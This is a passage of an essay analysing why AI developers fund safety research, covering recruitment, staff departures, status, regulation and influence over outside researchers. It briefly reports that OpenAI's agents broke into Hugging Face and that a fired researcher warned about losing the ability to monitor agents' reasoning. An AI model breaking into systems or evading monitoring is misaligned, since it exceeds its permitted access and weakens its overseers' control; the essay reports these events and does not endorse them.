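Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in a January 2016 email to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI published the email in March 2024, after Musk had sued. Sutskever was privately defending openness, which outsiders took for a principle, partly as a way to attract staff. He was not writing about safety, but a developer that pays for safety work for the same reason will have less use for it once it needs fewer researchers.

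Anthropic's fellowship for outside safety researchers is a more direct way to recruit. The company said in December 2025 that 40 per cent of its first group of fellows had since joined it full time. If each fellow costs about $125,000, as in the 2026 groups, that comes to a little over $310,000 for each person hired, before counting the value of the research. Anthropic can watch a candidate work for four months, and so learn much more than it would from an interview. The money spent on the other 60 per cent is also useful, especially if they go on to do safety work elsewhere. An employer interested only in hiring would not count that as a benefit, but it might still pay for them to find the people it wanted.

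Anthropic also mentions safety to applicants who won't be working on it. It has described itself as an AI safety and research company beside vacancies for product managers and prompt engineers on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. OpenAI's description on the same board called it a research and deployment company and added that some of its roles involved safety. Both companies evidently think that safety appeals to applicants, but adding a sentence to a job advert takes so little effort that a company would do it even if it attracted only a handful of people.

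Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, wrote that staff could disagree openly about safety and draw on independent organisations, and that this was "part of what made OpenAI special" (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Their dispute with OpenAI gives them a reason to praise its old habits, but their description fits the economists' idea of a benefit that workers value alongside pay, and OpenAI could provide this one almost for free. They also feared that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI has made its remaining safety jobs less attractive.

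### Who has left, and why

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and criticised its plans for advertising in ChatGPT in the New York Times. Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026) presented these departures as part of an exodus, but the two had different complaints. A bigger budget for alignment research would probably not have kept either of them.

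Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. The Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision, according to KJZZ. The agents that broke in belonged to OpenAI. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares had vested, NDTV reported, so he gave up money. His case points to a limit on how much a safety team can help a developer keep staff, because Anthropic cannot reassure an employee about a competitor's models by hiring more safety researchers.

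Three resignations in eight months are also too few to show that safety staff are leaving unusually fast. Glass.ai linked 373 people to safety work at four developers. If, for illustration, a modest 10 per cent of them changed jobs each year, about three would leave every month, and most of those departures would go unreported. The public cases are still useful evidence of why some people leave.

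OpenAI had already lost a larger group. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left by May 2024, including Jan Leike, who said that products had taken priority over safety. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two of the eight over alleged leaks. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise the company. Being willing to give up money to leave is the reverse of a compensating differential, because the company's whole pay package no longer made up for what he disliked about working there.

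The departures don't seem to have stopped OpenAI from doing safety research. The Future of Life Institute counted more safety papers from the company in 2024 and in 2025 than in 2023. People who were about to leave probably wrote some of the 2024 papers, and new staff may have been less willing to challenge their managers. Still, if OpenAI's leaders expected losing eight worried employees to cripple its research, the next two years would have reassured them.

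### Does fear of losing staff restrain a company?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in the autumn of 2026 that public criticism of AI companies has achieved a lot for the effort involved. One reason he gave is that companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. If he is right, a safety team protects a company from its employees' disapproval, and a company that cuts the team to save money risks losing other staff.

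OpenAI's staff have power over the company when they act together, but in 2023 they used it to save a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted. After the board dismissed Altman that November, most of them threatened to leave unless he returned, as 80,000 Hours recounted the following month. Transformer reports that 95 per cent signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he was back within days. Four of the eight safety-minded people who later left, including Kokotajlo and Leike, appear not to have signed. A company that fears its staff will pay attention to whatever most of them want, which in this case was Altman's return.

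Opinion may have shifted since then. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". There were about three times as many signatories as safety staff Glass.ai had found at the four developers. Even if Glass.ai's count was too low and some signatories worked at other companies, many probably did not work on safety. Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The similar title suggests that he had noticed the letter, but the Hugging Face break-in, also in July, might have persuaded him without it.

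A threat to resign restrains a company only if losing the people would cost more than giving in, so it matters how many people make the threat. Suppose, using invented figures, that a three-week delay to a launch would cost a developer $100 million, and that replacing a researcher costs $5 million in pay, recruiting and lost time. If five researchers threaten to quit, they put $25 million at risk, so a manager who cares only about money launches on time. If 50 threaten to quit, they put $250 million at risk, and the manager should wait. A small safety team can therefore rarely force a delay unless it convinces the engineers to join it.

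OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers is evidence against at least the simple form of Wiblin's claim. A company terrified of looking bad to its staff would probably not have dismissed three well-known safety researchers in simultaneous meetings, as Wiblin himself says OpenAI did. But OpenAI then worked hard to limit the damage. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also promised to go ahead with outside assessors and agreed that people must remain able to monitor how advanced models reason.

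That note could have been written for employees, but lawmakers were also watching, and it would have suited both audiences. On this evidence, fear of losing staff affects how a company explains itself and probably leads it to make some concessions, but none of these episodes shows that this fear has stopped a launch.

Employees may also be losing some of their leverage, now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. If developers need fewer engineers, each resignation will harm them less, though the few people who direct the models could become harder to replace.

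### Wanting to be admired

A developer may fund safety work because its leaders want respect from researchers they will never hire. This motive is easy to confuse with recruiting, since the same paper can impress both those researchers and job applicants. In his working paper, Stern describes science as a system in which researchers work for credit from their peers, and the people who run AI laboratories began their careers in that system. A well-regarded paper on deception in language models brings them that credit even if nobody applies for a job because of it.

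Developers also have a commercial reason to take part in open science, which can be mistaken for vanity. Stern discusses the economist Nathan Rosenberg's argument that a company has to do its own research to understand other people's discoveries early and judge which ones matter. Publishing safety papers also gets a developer invited to the workshops where outsiders discuss unpublished results.

A founder who believes that AI could kill millions of people, and builds it anyway, also has a strong reason to think of himself as the responsible one, and a safety team helps him believe it. This motive is very close to sincere concern and can lead him to fund exactly the same work. The difference should appear when the work fails. A founder who is worried about the danger will want to know whether the team's methods work and will move money away from those that don't, while one who mainly wants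 a clear conscience may be satisfied that the team exists.

Rivalry strengthens the desire for status. Musk and Altman each claimed in court that he was the one who had stayed faithful to OpenAI's mission. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that put more emphasis on safety, and Wiblin complains that Anthropic markets itself as "the good guys". On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would too. The speed of his promise suggests that he was responding to Anthropic, not only weighing the benefits of outside evaluation. He may have been competing for moral standing, but he may also have worried that researchers or officials would compare the two companies.

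A hiring freeze would help show whether a developer funds research to recruit or to gain status. A recruiter would have less reason to sponsor fellowships and conference dinners during the freeze, while a founder who enjoyed being admired would want to continue. The recipients also help to show the motive, since a developer seeking recruits should fund doctoral students and young engineers who might accept a job, rather than the famous professors who never would but whose support would bring status. Anthropic's fellowship looks like recruiting by this test, while OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, which supports established academics, looks less like it.

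The best evidence would be in developers' hiring records. An economist could take safety researchers who had offers from two developers, compare the pay, computing power and freedom to publish in each offer, as Stern did for biologists, and see which offer each researcher took. If researchers regularly turned down an extra $200,000 to join the company with the stronger safety team, such a team would be worth a lot of money to a developer as a way to recruit. If they didn't, a developer that kept advertising its safety work to researchers would probably have another reason for doing so. Developers already know what they offered and who declined, and could give an outside economist the records without names.

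### Should careful people take these jobs?

If a safety team attracts talented people to a developer, some of them will end up making its models more capable. Critics have therefore asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, and some want Anthropic's jobs removed too. They argue that a company can use its safety staff to argue against stricter rules and to reassure idealistic engineers who are unsure about applying. They also consider some safety jobs nearly ceremonial, because a small team can't keep up with colleagues building larger models as fast as they can. 80,000 Hours took down one software job that seemed to be mainly capability work, but kept listing other jobs at these companies.

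The experiments on social responsibility give the critics some support. In Hedblom and colleagues' experiment, four sentences about charity attracted people to ordinary data-entry work, and talk of safety could likewise attract engineers to ordinary product work. Hedblom and colleagues also cite an experiment by List and Momeni in which an employer's social responsibility led some workers to behave worse, perhaps because they felt they had already done their share of good. Engineers who know their company has a safety team might also take less care. This is speculation, but a developer could test it by comparing how often groups with and without safety colleagues report problems.

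People who defend taking these jobs reply that AI companies should have careful people on staff. They say safety staff learn what a company is really doing and can change the minds of the capability researchers they have lunch with. If managers ignore a warning, there is at least a written record of it, and an employee can become a whistleblower in a way that an outsider cannot. Critics answer that commercial pressure has usually pushed company politics the wrong way, and they ask when these insiders will speak up if they haven't already.

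Korbak's experience supports both sides because, if his account is right, he had real influence at OpenAI and lost his job for using it. In a post reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and he credits METR with revealing the scale of the incident. METR needed someone inside OpenAI who understood the systems and would answer its questions. Korbak also says he spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. He believes OpenAI dismissed him for these warnings, which OpenAI denies.

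When a careful person turns down a safety job, the developer will usually hire somebody else, and its safety team will look just as reassuring from outside with 118 members as with 119. One refusal therefore does almost nothing to make the developer look less responsible, but it may remove a good deal of influence if the replacement is less willing to argue with managers. An organisation such as 80,000 Hours could have a larger effect because it advises thousands of people. If it persuaded most careful researchers to stay away, a developer would find it much harder to present itself as responsible, and it would also have fewer people who could tell it when a model was unsafe. The concern that safety staff give a developer cover is therefore a better reason for an adviser to warn applicants about a company's record than for any one applicant to turn down a job in which they could refuse to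 approve a dangerous release.

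## Is safety spending a way to avoid or shape regulation?

Developers have good reason to care what lawmakers think of their safety work, because managers can overrule an employee who refuses to approve a release but not a court. Lawmakers who believe that a company already takes enough care may pass a milder law, or none. Economists call it pre-emptive self-regulation when a company restrains itself voluntarily to make binding rules less likely or less strict. Companies in other industries appear to have done this. A grant to safety researchers would need only a tiny effect on lawmakers to pay for itself, but the best-documented attempts to influence AI rules are lawsuits, election spending and a draft bill.

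### How voluntary restraint can keep a law away

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how a company can avoid regulation by voluntarily cutting its pollution. In the model, the company first decides how much to cut, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive because people have to organise and compete with the company's lobbyists. If the company has already cut enough that the further improvement from a law would be worth less than the campaign would cost, the public doesn't campaign.

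Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public and that winning it would cost $40 million. If the company does nothing, the public campaigns and comes out $60 million ahead. If the company volunteers restraint worth *W* million dollars, a law would add only 100 − *W*, and a campaign is worthwhile only while

100 − *W* > 40.

The company therefore volunteers restraint worth $60 million and avoids the rest. The public gets $60 million, the same as it would have had after paying for a campaign. The company keeps the public out of politics by making it better off, whereas companies usually keep a rival out of their market by making its prospects worse.

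If the campaign would cost $90 million instead, the company needs to offer only $10 million worth of voluntary restraint. An angry and well-organised public can therefore get more out of a company even when no law passes. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases when membership grew. That fits the theory, but conservationists are also customers and employees, so a company worried only about its reputation might have done the same. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, mentions another possible explanation, that pollution is a symptom of inefficient production and cutting it saves money.

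The theory fits AI less well, because the public can't measure the risk from a model as it can measure tonnes of a chemical. If people think a company's safety work is worth $60 million to them when it is worth $5 million, the company avoids the law cheaply and the public loses. Funding research also doesn't limit a developer's own conduct, as a promise to test its models before release would. A developer can pay a university to study alignment and still release whatever it likes.

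### When a $7.5 million gift pays for itself

A company that cares only about regulation should make a gift if the gift saves more in expected costs than it takes out of the bank. Let *C* be the cost of a rule to the company, *G* the size of the gift, and *d* the amount by which the gift lowers the chance of the rule. The gift pays for itself when

*d* × *C* > *G*.

If a rule would cost OpenAI $500 million, its $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project would break even by lowering the chance of the rule by 1.5 percentage points (*d* = 7.5/500 = 0.015), for example from 40 per cent to 38.5 per cent. If the rule were certain to pass, the gift would break even by reducing the cost of compliance by 1.5 per cent. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, postponing the cost by a year saves about $45 million, so the gift would also break even if it raised the chance of a year's delay by about 17 percentage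 points.

Companies can also split the cost of a gift. If the same rule would cost each of five companies $500 million, each would like the other four to pay for the gift. A joint fund solves that problem. If each company contributes $1.5 million, the gift has to lower the chance of the rule by only 0.3 percentage points for them to break even. Four rivals set up the AI Safety Fund together, an arrangement that would make equal sense whether they wanted to share the cost of avoiding a law or the cost of research.

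This arithmetic shows that the gift could make financial sense as a way to avoid regulation, but it can't show that any company gave for that reason. Nobody, including the company, can detect a change of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of a law. A company thinking only about regulation would also compare the gift with its other options. If $7.5 million of lobbying lowered the chance by 3 points, it would save an expected $15 million, and lobbying would be the better choice. If the safety researchers found something alarming and the chance of the rule rose by one point, the gift would cost the company another $5 million in expectation.

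### What other companies' charity has bought

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, looked for political motives in the giving of 324 charitable foundations of large American companies between 1998 and 2014. Companies have to disclose the issues on which they lobby Congress, and particular committees handle each issue, so the researchers could see when a member of Congress became more important to a company. They could then check whether the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. They compared each foundation's gifts to a district with its gifts to the same district at other times, so a company's habit of giving more where it has a factory can't explain the result.

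Corporate foundations gave more to a district when its member of Congress mattered more to the company. Their gifts fell when the member left Congress, since the replacement had less seniority, and later recovered. A charity with a member of Congress on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a similar charity without one.

To estimate how much of the giving was political, the researchers compared it with donations from the companies' political action committees (PACs), which give money to candidates. When the number of issues linking a company to a member rose by 1 per cent, PAC donations rose by 0.637 per cent and charitable gifts by 0.040 per cent. Assume that PAC money is entirely political, and that the political part of charity responds in the same way while the rest doesn't respond at all. If *s* is the political share of charity, then

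*s* × 0.637 = 0.040,

so *s* is about 6.3 per cent. Applied to the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014, that comes to about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what PACs gave candidates in a year. The estimate depends on the assumptions. If a committee seat makes PAC money more useful by twice as much as it does charity, the share doubles to 12.6 per cent. On either figure, most corporate giving showed no political pattern. The study also didn't measure what the companies got in return.

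American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they finalise it, and officials may trust a charity's comment more than a company's. A second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from corporate foundations. A charity that had received a grant in the previous year was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. Their comments were also most alike in wording in the year after the grant, even when compared only with the same pair's comments at other times. When a recent grant recipient had commented alongside the company, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment.

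The charities may have taken the companies' positions in exchange for money, or the companies may have picked charities that already agreed with them and funded them so they could speak. The second explanation is more innocent, but it requires companies to find their allies just as the two sides came to agree. Either way, an official who doesn't know about the grant is misled, because two comments that look independent have the same money behind them. Bertrand and colleagues quote a Monsanto executive who wrote, about advocates the company funded, that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background".

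The Alignment Project's donors are publicly known and don't pick the projects, so the programme is poorly suited to hidden influence of this kind. The OpenAI Foundation's $50 million for community organisations looks more like the giving in the first study, because a politician can claim credit for a local arts centre but gains little from a theorem in complexity theory. This resemblance is no evidence that the Foundation chose recipients for political reasons. An economist could check by comparing its grants with the committee seats of local politicians, and by seeing whether its recipients comment on AI rules.

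### Did the money follow the summits?

Several of the best-known safety announcements came close to a government event.

| Date | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make voluntary commitments at the White House (21 July) | OpenAI announces Superalignment (5 July); four companies found the Frontier Model Forum (26 July) |
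| October–November 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI (30 October); Britain hosts the first AI safety summit (1–2 November) | Four companies and several philanthropists launch the AI Safety Fund (25 October) |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | OpenAI offers its Fast Grants |
| May 2024 | Second summit, in Seoul | Sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks |
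| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Anthropic and Amazon Web Services back the new Alignment Project |
| February 2026 | Summit in New Delhi | OpenAI and Microsoft join the Alignment Project |
| September–November 2026 | White House accord; Democrats win both houses of Congress | OpenAI signs agreements with four evaluators |

In their White House commitments, the companies agreed to set up or join a body for sharing good safety practice. Four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum five days later, so they must have planned it in advance. But the commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same ground, which suggests that preventing regulation was not their only purpose.

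The other pairs are weaker evidence. Governments ask companies for something to announce at a summit, and companies save good news for a day when ministers and reporters will be present. The date of an announcement can therefore depend on a summit even if the company decided to spend the money months earlier for another reason.

Government events are also so frequent that some matches would happen by chance. Suppose there are six in a year and an observer counts any grant announced within two weeks before or after one. If these four-week periods don't overlap, they cover 24 weeks of the year, so a grant announced on a random date would count as a match 46 per cent of the time. The grants that Google DeepMind and its partners announced in June 2026 don't match any summit in the table, but an observer who looked beyond summits could match them to a draft AI bill that two members of Congress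 were circulating that month.

A better test would be a period when the threat of regulation fell. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, which made federal rules much less likely. Anthropic published nearly twice as many safety papers that year as in 2024, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published fewer. Regulation alone doesn't explain this difference. But the threat didn't disappear. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and states kept legislating.

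### What the law requires and what the accord asks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show they comply by following the July 2025 code of practice. Signing the code is optional, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers must give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. They must also bring in independent evaluators for a new model unless it is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

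California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they must disclose how much they used them. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers, SB 315.

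These laws make some safety work useless as evidence of a voluntary motive. Anthropic chose to publish a safety framework in 2023, but California now requires one. Only work beyond the legal minimum can show what a company would do freely. If a developer spends $20 million on testing and bare compliance would cost $15 million, $5 million is voluntary. Outsiders can't tell how much of the spending is voluntary, particularly under the European code, which doesn't specify how many staff are enough. A company that expects a law next year may also start to comply early, and its preparations will look like generosity until the law takes effect.

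Voluntary safety work can shape a law as well as delay it. SB 53 requires each developer to write its own safety framework, which the leading companies were already doing. When a law adopts a company's existing practices, the company has little to change, and lawmakers who start from those practices may not think to require anything else. But lawmakers could also see that frameworks were practical because some companies had already tried them.

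In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. OpenAI cited the accord as a reason for its deals with outside evaluators, so its spending on them is not legally required, but it is not entirely OpenAI's own idea either. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed such initiatives but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

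### Elections, lobbyists and lawsuits

Companies also try to influence rules directly, and some spend more on that than on safety grants. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Schleifer's report and describes the withdrawal as a retreat by opponents of regulation. The remaining $40 million is still more than the Alignment Project's total funding.

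Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI rules. That money would have paid for about 160 of its safety fellows. OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, less than a quarter of what it gave to the Alignment Project. But these disclosures leave out executives' personal donations and what trade associations spend on their members' behalf.

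xAI went to court. It sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as did the US Justice Department, and the state rewrote the Act before any judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Other efforts failed. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, and he signed it.

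Meta and xAI are the obvious candidates for the companies most hostile to regulation, and neither appears among the donors to the two main joint funds. If safety grants were mainly a tool against regulation, these companies should be keen to make them. Their absence is only weak evidence against the regulatory motive, since there are few companies and they differ in many other ways. A company with a generous safety programme may also be politically active. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study by Richter which found that companies with very good or very bad records of social responsibility lobby more than those in between.

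The large number of state laws helps explain why much of the lobbying is now about pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Using its own assumptions, CCIA also estimated that pre-emption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax from faster adoption of AI. A company that dislikes following dozens of laws would gain far more from an act of Congress than from using research grants to impress state legislatures.

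### Why would a company ask for a law?

Some developers have supported binding rules, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with evaluators given the same access as employees. He also proposed a power to block a model's training or use when its safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. Under his proposal, companies that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused.

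He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try waiting only 14 days. A company worried about both the danger and its rivals should ask for a law stricter than its own voluntary practice, even though this can look hypocritical. If it waits three months alone, a less careful competitor may overtake it, but nobody gains an advantage if everyone has to wait.

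Critics reply that regulation protects established companies. Innes and Sam (2008) suggest that a company might volunteer to pollute less partly because its example may encourage tighter standards, which raise its rivals' costs. Fixed compliance costs add to the protection because they take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying with a law costs any developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it, and a company with $500 million spends 4 per cent.

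Anthropic's proposals partly answer this criticism. Its June 2026 framework covers developers of very large models only if they have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up would be exempt, though a challenger just above the threshold would still find the cost harder to bear than Anthropic would. Amodei's November proposals on China are harder to separate from his company's interests. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and to act against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. He argues that a secure American lead would give companies time to be careful, but these measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

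### The draft that Anthropic sent to Congress

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing privately with congressional offices. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* that the company confirmed it was circulating the draft. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent evaluation. A company that wanted no regulation would be unlikely to propose such real duties.

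The argument was about who could stop a dangerous model. Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Wiblin adds that an order would expire after 45 days, and the department would then have to prove its whole case again. He doubts that a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction in the following year would clearly count as imminent.

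The draft would also have overridden the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July. FRONTIER would override many of the same state rules, but it would set standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Hashim also reads the draft as an attempt to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Wiblin thinks that was probably the intention, but he notes that the leaked text doesn't connect the clause on suspending models to the part that overrides state law, so the states would have kept that power.

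Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, defended the draft as "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, although weaker than FRONTIER. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes him crediting it with better rules on evaluators' access to information. Bullock also pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the government's emergency powers if they expected a president to abuse them. Anthropic had reason to expect such abuse, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

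Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as slowing the pace of development were too new to put into legal language. He said the thresholds came from California law. He also said that courts should guard against abuse of so large a power, but that the bar must not be so high that the power can't be used. The company promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the revision would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

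Distrust of the Trump administration explains the weak federal power to stop a model, but not why the draft would have weakened the states. Wiblin suggests that Anthropic could have let state attorneys general go to the same court, as a second way to stop a reckless company without giving the president more power. Commercial interest explains the restriction on states more easily, since Anthropic would have dealt with one federal regulator instead of several state ones. The company may also have thought that Congress wouldn't pass any safety bill without pre-emption. Cimino said that some members have deep reservations about a bill that doesn't constrain state or federal regulation.

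That compromise soon became less politically necessary. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Lori Trahan, FRONTIER's Democratic sponsor, announced that her bill would let stricter state laws survive. Amodei's proposals of 30 November also called for a federal minimum that states could exceed. He may have listened to critics of the October draft, but by then Trahan had already made the change and her party was about to control the House, so supporting it was much easier for Anthropic than it would have been in October.

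## Does a developer's money change what outsiders study and say?

A law that requires independent testing is only useful if the testers are free to report bad news. Many of the people able to test a frontier model depend on its developer for money, computing credits or access. In medicine, company-funded research tends to favour its funders. The evidence about AI research is thinner and mostly correlational. For the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies' control over access and publication looks like a bigger threat to independence than the companies' money.

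### Influence without a bribe

A developer can affect outside research in four ways. It chooses which questions to fund, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it listed the problems it most wanted its Fast Grants to address. It decides who may use an unreleased model or see internal data. It can demand a say over what researchers publish. Finally, a researcher who hopes for another grant may leave out a criticism, even if the company would never have asked her to remove it.

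A developer's money can change what outsiders study and say even if every scientist is honest. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods suit it and then doesn't interfere with their work. These scientists report exactly what they find, but because they have more money than colleagues who would have found something else, they publish more and advance faster in their careers.

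Suppose 100 teams study whether a type of model is dangerous, and each publishes one paper a year. Half use a method that finds danger 60 per cent of the time, and half use one that finds it 20 per cent of the time, so 40 of the 100 papers report danger. A company then funds only the teams using the second method, and each now publishes three papers a year. The field now produces 200 papers a year, and 60 of them report danger, 30 from each group. The share reporting danger has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent, although no scientist has changed a result.

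A developer that gives researchers computing credits can unintentionally influence what they study. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research on human subjects, such as experiments on emotional reliance on chatbots. The main barriers were shortages of time, funding and access to participants. API credits make experiments on models cheaper, but they provide none of these, so experiments on people remain as expensive as before.

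Evidence that a company's money influences outside researchers isn't enough to show why the company gave it. Leaders who fear AI will fund researchers who seem to them to be working on the right problems, and those researchers will usually agree with them. A company trying to buy support would pick many of the same people.

### What studies of sponsored research found

The best numbers come from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined research comparing drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that were not. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results, so if 50 of 100 independent studies did, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard quality checks,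 so a reader applying those checks would not have caught the difference.

This is a correlation. Manufacturers may pay mostly for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce a gap without any bias. They may also bias the results by comparing their drug with a weak dose of a rival. The review can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked up the funding of AI professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This figure doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's research.

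For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 for corporate funders. The share with industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These are minimum figures, since authors don't always acknowledge their funders. In the last five years of the data, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also cited one another slightly more often than other papers did.

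The citation figures would look the same whether the money bought better equipment and so led to better papers, or companies picked researchers who were already successful. The data also cover AI research in general and end before most of today's safety grants began. But they do show that a small share of papers can attract a large share of attention, so a company doesn't have to fund most of a field to affect what everyone reads.

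Bak-Coleman and colleagues support their argument with examples, not a measurement. In one example, Meta studied whether Facebook improved well-being and accepted p-values below 0.1 as evidence of a benefit. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large by chance alone. In later research on the 2020 election, people who left the platform cast 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes. The researchers treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the earlier threshold. However, correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and different projects often use different thresholds. The example shows how much a technical choice can matter, but not that Meta made the choice to hide an effect.

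None of this evidence is causal, because nobody assigned the funding at random. Bertrand and colleagues came closer with their study of comments on federal rules, but they couldn't tell whether the money had changed a charity's position. The Alignment Project could support a better test. In a few years, an economist could compare its weakest winners with the strongest shortlisted applicants it rejected. If the winners had become noticeably less critical of the donors, the money would be the most likely explanation.

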